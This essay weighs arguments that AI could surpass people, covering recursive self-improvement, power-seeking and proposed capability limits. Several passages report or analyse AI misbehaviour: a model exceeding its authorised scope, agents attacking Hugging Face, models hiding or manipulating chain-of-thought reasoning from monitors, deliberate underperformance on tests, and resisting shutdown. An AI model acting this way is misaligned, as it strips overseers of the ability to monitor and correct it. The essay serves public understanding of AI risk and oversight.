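Language models can now discuss human values in detail. In 2019 Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun were still debating whether AI could ever understand those values, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. This is real progress, because a system can't respect a wish it doesn't understand. Some researchers believe that most of the work is now done, which *No, alignment isn’t solved* disputes. Häggström's paperclip maximiser would also understand human values, but it would keep making paperclips because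 that is its goal.

Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But he wrote on 6 September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Reuters.

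## What follows for the concern that AI will surpass people

A model can do damage by going beyond what its owner authorised, without being cleverer than anyone. The larger concern is that AI will surpass people altogether. The three-step argument shows at most that nothing prevents this, so anyone who expects it needs further reasons.

### Four different claims

Someone who worries that AI will surpass people may mean that this is possible, likely, near or dangerous. Each claim needs a further premise.

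| Claim | What it needs besides freedom from the human pattern |
|---|---|
| It is possible | Some program that people could afford to run is better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task that matters |
| It is likely | Developers keep looking for such a program, their methods can find it, and nobody stops them |
| It is near | Little work remains, or the work speeds up |
| It is dangerous | Such systems would act against people's interests, or help someone who does, and safeguards would fail |

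A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. LeCun, for example, expects machines to surpass people eventually, but he doesn't think language models alone will surpass people, and he thinks people can keep machines that do under control.

The claims are also less likely to be true together than separately. Suppose someone gives AI an 80% chance of surpassing people this century, a 40% chance of doing so by 2040 if it happens at all, and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it happens by then. The chance of such a catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 6.4%. This person thinks it is unlikely but still has good reason to worry, since few people would board an aircraft with a 6% chance of crashing.

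### Why the human level is not an obvious stopping point

The argument that AI could surpass people starts from limits on human ability that are specific to human bodies. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and the brain already uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Brain cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, while the switches in a computer chip can change state billions of times a second.

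Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people are probably near the bottom of the range of minds that could build a technological civilisation, because our ancestors began building one about as soon as they were clever enough. This is a good reason to doubt that evolution happened to stop at the maximum possible intelligence, but it doesn't show how much higher intelligence can go.

Physics does limit computation. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10^(−21) joules, so a machine running on 20 watts, as the brain does, could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that matching the brain probably takes between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second. Even if each operation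 erased a thousand bits, the limit would be well above that range. Present chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum, so the cost of electricity will matter long before his limit does.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom describes three ways a system could surpass people. It could do what a person does but much faster, consist of many minds that work together, or think better.

The first two don't require any single mind to be smarter than a person. Suppose a model does research exactly as well as a good human researcher, but ten times as fast. A person works about 2,000 hours a year. The model can run for all 8,760 hours, so at ten times the speed it does 87,600 hours of work, or about 44 researcher-years. Training another researcher takes decades, but running another copy of the model takes only more chips. A company with enough chips for 1,000 copies would get about 44,000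 researcher-years of work every year.

OpenAI's own figure is much smaller. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every human workday in August. Kahn describes this as more than three days of research output, but the figure measures effort, not output. A person still had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours.

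Quality is harder to illustrate, because nobody can describe an idea that is beyond everyone. A 1999 chess game shows how far a large group can make up for lacking it. Kasparov played over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from several strong young players. The crowd played far better than its average member would have, and Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game, but he still won.

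Speed and numbers also help less when some of the work can't be sped up. If a new drug takes ten years to develop, including six years of trials that follow patients, AI that did everything else instantly would still need six years. Work is also hard to divide when each step depends on the result of the one before. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report by Phil Trammell of Epoch AI, who argues that such limits could delay runaway progress even after AI has taken over research and development.

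The first kind of delay slows AI research less than it slows medicine, because AI experiments run on computers. But those experiments need many chips. By one estimate, 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A thousand extra researchers may not speed up research much if they have to share the same chips.

### Good's argument

The claim that AI will soon surpass people often relies on an argument by the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence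 far behind. He added that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

People now call the process recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky gave the idea its modern form in the 2000s. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), he required the system to improve its capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that the process can run through a whole research organisation of people, AI agents, automatic tests and computers, so long as the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. It doesn't require a program that rewrites its own code. The same paper warns that AI's growing share of the research does not by itself show that such a cycle sustains itself.

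Good's premise, that the machine can design a better one, does not show that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because the premise holds whether the gains shrink or grow. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 points better on some scale. If each later improvement is half the size of the one before, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and they never add up to more than 20 points. If each improvement is instead a fifth larger, the gains are 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, and their total grows without limit until something else stops it.

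### Chollet's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet argued for the first kind of series in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), an essay he wrote two years before his definition of intelligence. He thinks that intelligence depends on a body and an environment as well as a brain. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not do well, because so much of what it is ready to learn concerns hands, faces and speech. Most of our ability also lies outside our heads, in language, books and tools. A person with an exceptional IQ who grew up without them would achieve little, and most people with exceptional IQs lead ordinary lives. Chollet concludes that a cleverer brain alone could not do much more than its surroundings allow.

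Chollet also points out that science is already a system that improves itself, since it produces instruments and methods that make for better science. Yet in his view it advances at a roughly steady pace, even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially. Each new discovery is harder to make than the last, and larger groups spend more of their time keeping up with one another.

Yudkowsky answered within days, in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. One of his main examples is the difference between people and chimpanzees. Our ancestors lived in much the same surroundings as theirs, with no libraries or laboratories, but better brains eventually let people build both, so the environment did not hold them at the chimpanzee's level. He also thinks we learn little from comparing people of high and average IQ, because the differences between human brains are very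 small compared with the gap between species. His reply to the octopus example is that a mind only has to suit our world, where the same physics holds everywhere, rather than every possible world.

The example of chimpanzees is a strong reply to the claim that environments cap intelligence. It is a weaker argument that AI could surpass people quickly, because people took hundreds of thousands of years to get from better brains to laboratories. An AI system would have laboratories from the start, but it would have to compete with people who also have them.

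Chollet's point about science is harder to dismiss. A defender of Good can rightly reply that the history of science tests only part of the loop, since the number of scientists grew while their brains stayed the same. But better minds might still not outpace the growing difficulty of the problems. That depends on which effect is larger, and economists have begun to measure both.

### Does self-improvement sustain itself yet?

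Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model the loop in three steps. Research makes training algorithms more efficient, so that a given amount of computing produces a better model. More efficient algorithms raise AI's capabilities. More capable AI then adds to the research. Progress accelerates by itself, with no growth in staff or chips, if

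r × c × e > 1

| Symbol | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| r | Percentage gain in efficiency that 1% more research effort eventually brings | About 1 |
| c | Points on the Epoch Capabilities Index gained when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7 | About 6.5 |
| e | Proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index | Perhaps 0.09 |

With r at 1 and c at 6.5, the product passes 1 only if e is above about 0.15, meaning that one more point on the index, roughly the step from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, would have to make research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues base their figure of 9% on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points on the index since early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit. Sixteen increases of 9% multiply to about four.

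In simplified terms, if somebody makes the algorithms 1% more efficient, AI gains about 0.065 points on the index. That adds about 0.6% to research effort, and so eventually another 0.6% to efficiency. The next round adds about 0.36%, and each later round adds less, so the original 1% ends up as about 2.5%. AI is therefore amplifying the progress people make, but it isn't yet sustaining an acceleration without them.

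This calculation is rough, as Cunningham and colleagues stress. They think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would put the true value of e even lower. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the benefit of each further point has probably been rising. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. So the threshold may not be far away, and companies could show how far by publishing data they now keep private.

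Passing the threshold would not guarantee an explosion either, because the loop can weaken again. Suppose training a model has two stages that each cost 1 unit, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times cheaper cuts the total cost from 2 units to 1.1. Making it a thousand times cheaper still leaves just over 1, so progress stalls until someone improves the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind. They also think an acceleration might bring rapid gains in algorithms, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, and much slower gains in everything else.

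Progress can be fast even if the loop is below the threshold. Companies are still buying more chips and hiring more people, and revenue from better models helps pay for both.

Pachocki is more confident than these figures justify. In a September post for OpenAI, he wrote that he strongly expects progress to continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement, based on internal results that outsiders can't examine. He gave a more specific reason in another OpenAI post in November. Mathematics had a sudden run of results once a model became good enough, and he thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, because people in that field have often overlooked simple ideas for years. This is possible, but a new training method, unlike a mathematical proof, has to be tested in experiments on real chips.

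Forecasters also disagree about which AI developments are near. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips with better algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%, though his forecast is about a different event and so doesn't contradict the other two.

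### One person or all of society?

Chollet's remark that most human ability lies outside our heads suggests another objection. A February 2026 article in The Conversation argues that tests compare AI with individuals, although human intelligence is collective. No scientist works alone, and a good group can outperform its best member. A machine that surpassed every individual would therefore not have surpassed humanity.

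The article is right about the standard, which makes "smarter than people" harder to achieve than it sounds. A system could beat any one engineer at designing an aircraft and still be unable to replace the industry that builds one. But the article also claims that AI systems process information in isolation and do not cooperate. That claim is hard to maintain after a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face five months later. Language models also learn much of what human groups have worked out, because they are trained on what those groups wrote.

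Copies of one AI model tend to make the same mistakes, more so than people in a group do, so a vote among the copies corrects few errors. A thousand copies may therefore be much less useful than a thousand independent researchers.

Comparing AI with society is more useful for judging which is more intelligent than for judging how dangerous AI is. A company or an army can harm a great many people without being cleverer than humanity. AI also would not be separate from society, since some parts of society would be using it against others.

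### Harm without human-like or general intelligence

In January 2003 a computer worm called Slammer spread to at least 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes. It consisted of 376 bytes of code and did nothing except copy itself to random addresses, but the traffic disrupted cash machines and an emergency call centre. Slammer had no intelligence. It caused this disruption because it copied itself quickly and many computers had the same flaw.

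A more capable system could find new flaws by itself. Kahn reports Pachocki's view that models already have superhuman abilities at breaking into and out of computer systems. If so, the same models' inability to fold laundry does not protect a hospital network. A missing ability makes a system safer only if the harmful task requires it. Kelly's argument that minds cannot be ranked on one scale therefore offers little reassurance, since a single ability can make a system dangerous.

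Narrow systems can do great harm quickly, but people can usually stop them once they understand what is happening. Engineers stopped Slammer by blocking the one kind of message it used, and it could not respond. The worry is that people may be unable to stop a general system even when they understand what it is doing. It might try another route, persuade an employee to help, or notice that someone was about to switch it off.

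### Would an intelligent machine want power?

LeCun thinks this worry confuses intelligence with a wish to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people want to dominate one another because they evolved as social animals, and rank brought them food and mates. LeCun has often remarked that orangutans are also clever, but they live mostly alone and have no such drive. Machines did not evolve this way, so they will have the drive only if someone builds it in.

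The usual reply is that a machine could seek power without wanting it for its own sake. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom later in more detail, that money, computing power and continued operation are useful for almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. Even with no fear of death, it has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

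An example shows why this holds for many goals. Suppose a system can accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which lets it choose among nine others. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes in a random order, there is a 90% chance that its favourite is one of the nine that require it to keep running. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

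But developers don't choose goals at random. They can train a system to accept being switched off, and if they succeed, the outcome it ranks highest is the tenth. LeCun made a similar argument in a 2019 public exchange with Russell, saying that only incompetent designers would build a powerful machine without a way to add new terms to its objective when it misbehaved.

This would be a good answer if developers wrote the system's goal directly. But a trained system learns its goal from rewards, and it may earn the most reward by behaving well only where someone can see. LeCun is right that intelligence alone doesn't produce ambition, which also follows from the orthogonality thesis, but Omohundro and Bostrom are right that AI can be dangerous without ambition. It is still disputed whether developers can reliably train limits into systems that pursue long-term goals, and at present they can't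 do so reliably even for systems that pursue short-term ones.

People who agree about this evidence can still disagree about what to do. An essay in Nautilus applies the precautionary principle, which would require companies to show that their products are safe before anyone had to show that they are not. The principle is a rule for acting under uncertainty and adds no evidence that AI is dangerous. But it makes the four claims less important, because it applies even if serious harm has only been shown to be possible.

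### Proposals to limit how capable AI becomes

Some AI developers now want to limit AI. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year, and that an international agency, like the one for nuclear energy, might inspect the largest projects. At the time, this was a plan for a fairly distant future.

By October 2026 the discussion had moved from the rate of progress to its end point. At The Curve, a yearly conference in Berkeley for AI executives, officials and researchers, several speakers said that people may want to limit how intelligent a system can become. Newton (2026), who reported the remarks in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, could not name the speakers under the conference's rules, and they gave few details. He lists possible limits, such as restricting the use of advanced models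 in AI research, the computing power available to a system, or the number of copies it may run. He also notes that no one has the means to enforce such limits, that no single company or country could impose them, and that the US government opposes them.

Pachocki made a more definite proposal in November. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, expressed in perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the current monitoring method, in which people or other programs read a model's chain of thought. That method is becoming less useful because, according to Kahn, the newest models can manipulate what they write there and sometimes complete complicated tasks without writing anything.

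On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, adopted much of this in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which can rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They also propose requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can monitor the models.

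Altman and Brockman's reason for the first principle is that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond our control if it were vastly beyond our understanding. People rely on experts they don't fully understand, such as surgeons, but they can ask another surgeon or look at how earlier patients fared. A second opinion would be a much weaker check if it could only come from a similar machine.

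Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to one that didn't. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that the role of governments is undecided and that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's perplexity scores because they come from the company's private code. In a message reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman himself called the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

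OpenAI also has a commercial interest in common rules. It says it paused work on its most capable models in September without knowing whether other companies were as careful, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. That is a fair argument for shared standards, but limits that bind every company also protect whichever one is ahead. Anthropic was moving in a similar direction. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation on the same day, and that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

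### Can anyone measure what they want to limit?

Limits on computing power are the easiest to check, because chips and electricity are hard to hide, but they restrict intelligence only indirectly. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years under a fixed limit, a developer could train a model that would have needed 27 times as much computing power at the start. The limit would have to keep falling to have the same effect, and someone would have to measure capability to know how fast to lower it. A limit on the number of copies is also indirect, since one fast copy can do the work of ten slow ones.

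Limits based on perplexity track ability more closely, but Kaplan's figures show that they miss most of what reinforcement learning adds. A developer could stop at the agreed perplexity and keep making the model more capable by other means. For such reasons, Pachocki, Altman and Brockman all want to combine perplexity with other evaluations. Those evaluations also have problems. Benchmarks quickly stop being useful, and Pachocki expects models to become more aware of being tested. A model that recognises a test might do worse on purpose.

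A limit set "relative to people" raises a further difficulty, because it requires a scale that measures both people and machines. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is not a useful one. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues reported in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even fairly small models of the time predicted text better than people did. By that measure AI had surpassed us before ChatGPT existed, yet few people think a limit should have applied then. Tests that people can take work better up to the human level, but above it they provide no units for stating how much smarter a machine may become.

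Monitoring may therefore be the more practical basis for a first threshold, because it depends on what people can do and does not require ranking minds. Developers can test it by planting misbehaviour and counting how many cases the monitors catch. Catching 98 of 100 cases would be good evidence about the kinds of misbehaviour the testers thought of, but weaker evidence about a more capable model, which might misbehave in ways they did not anticipate.
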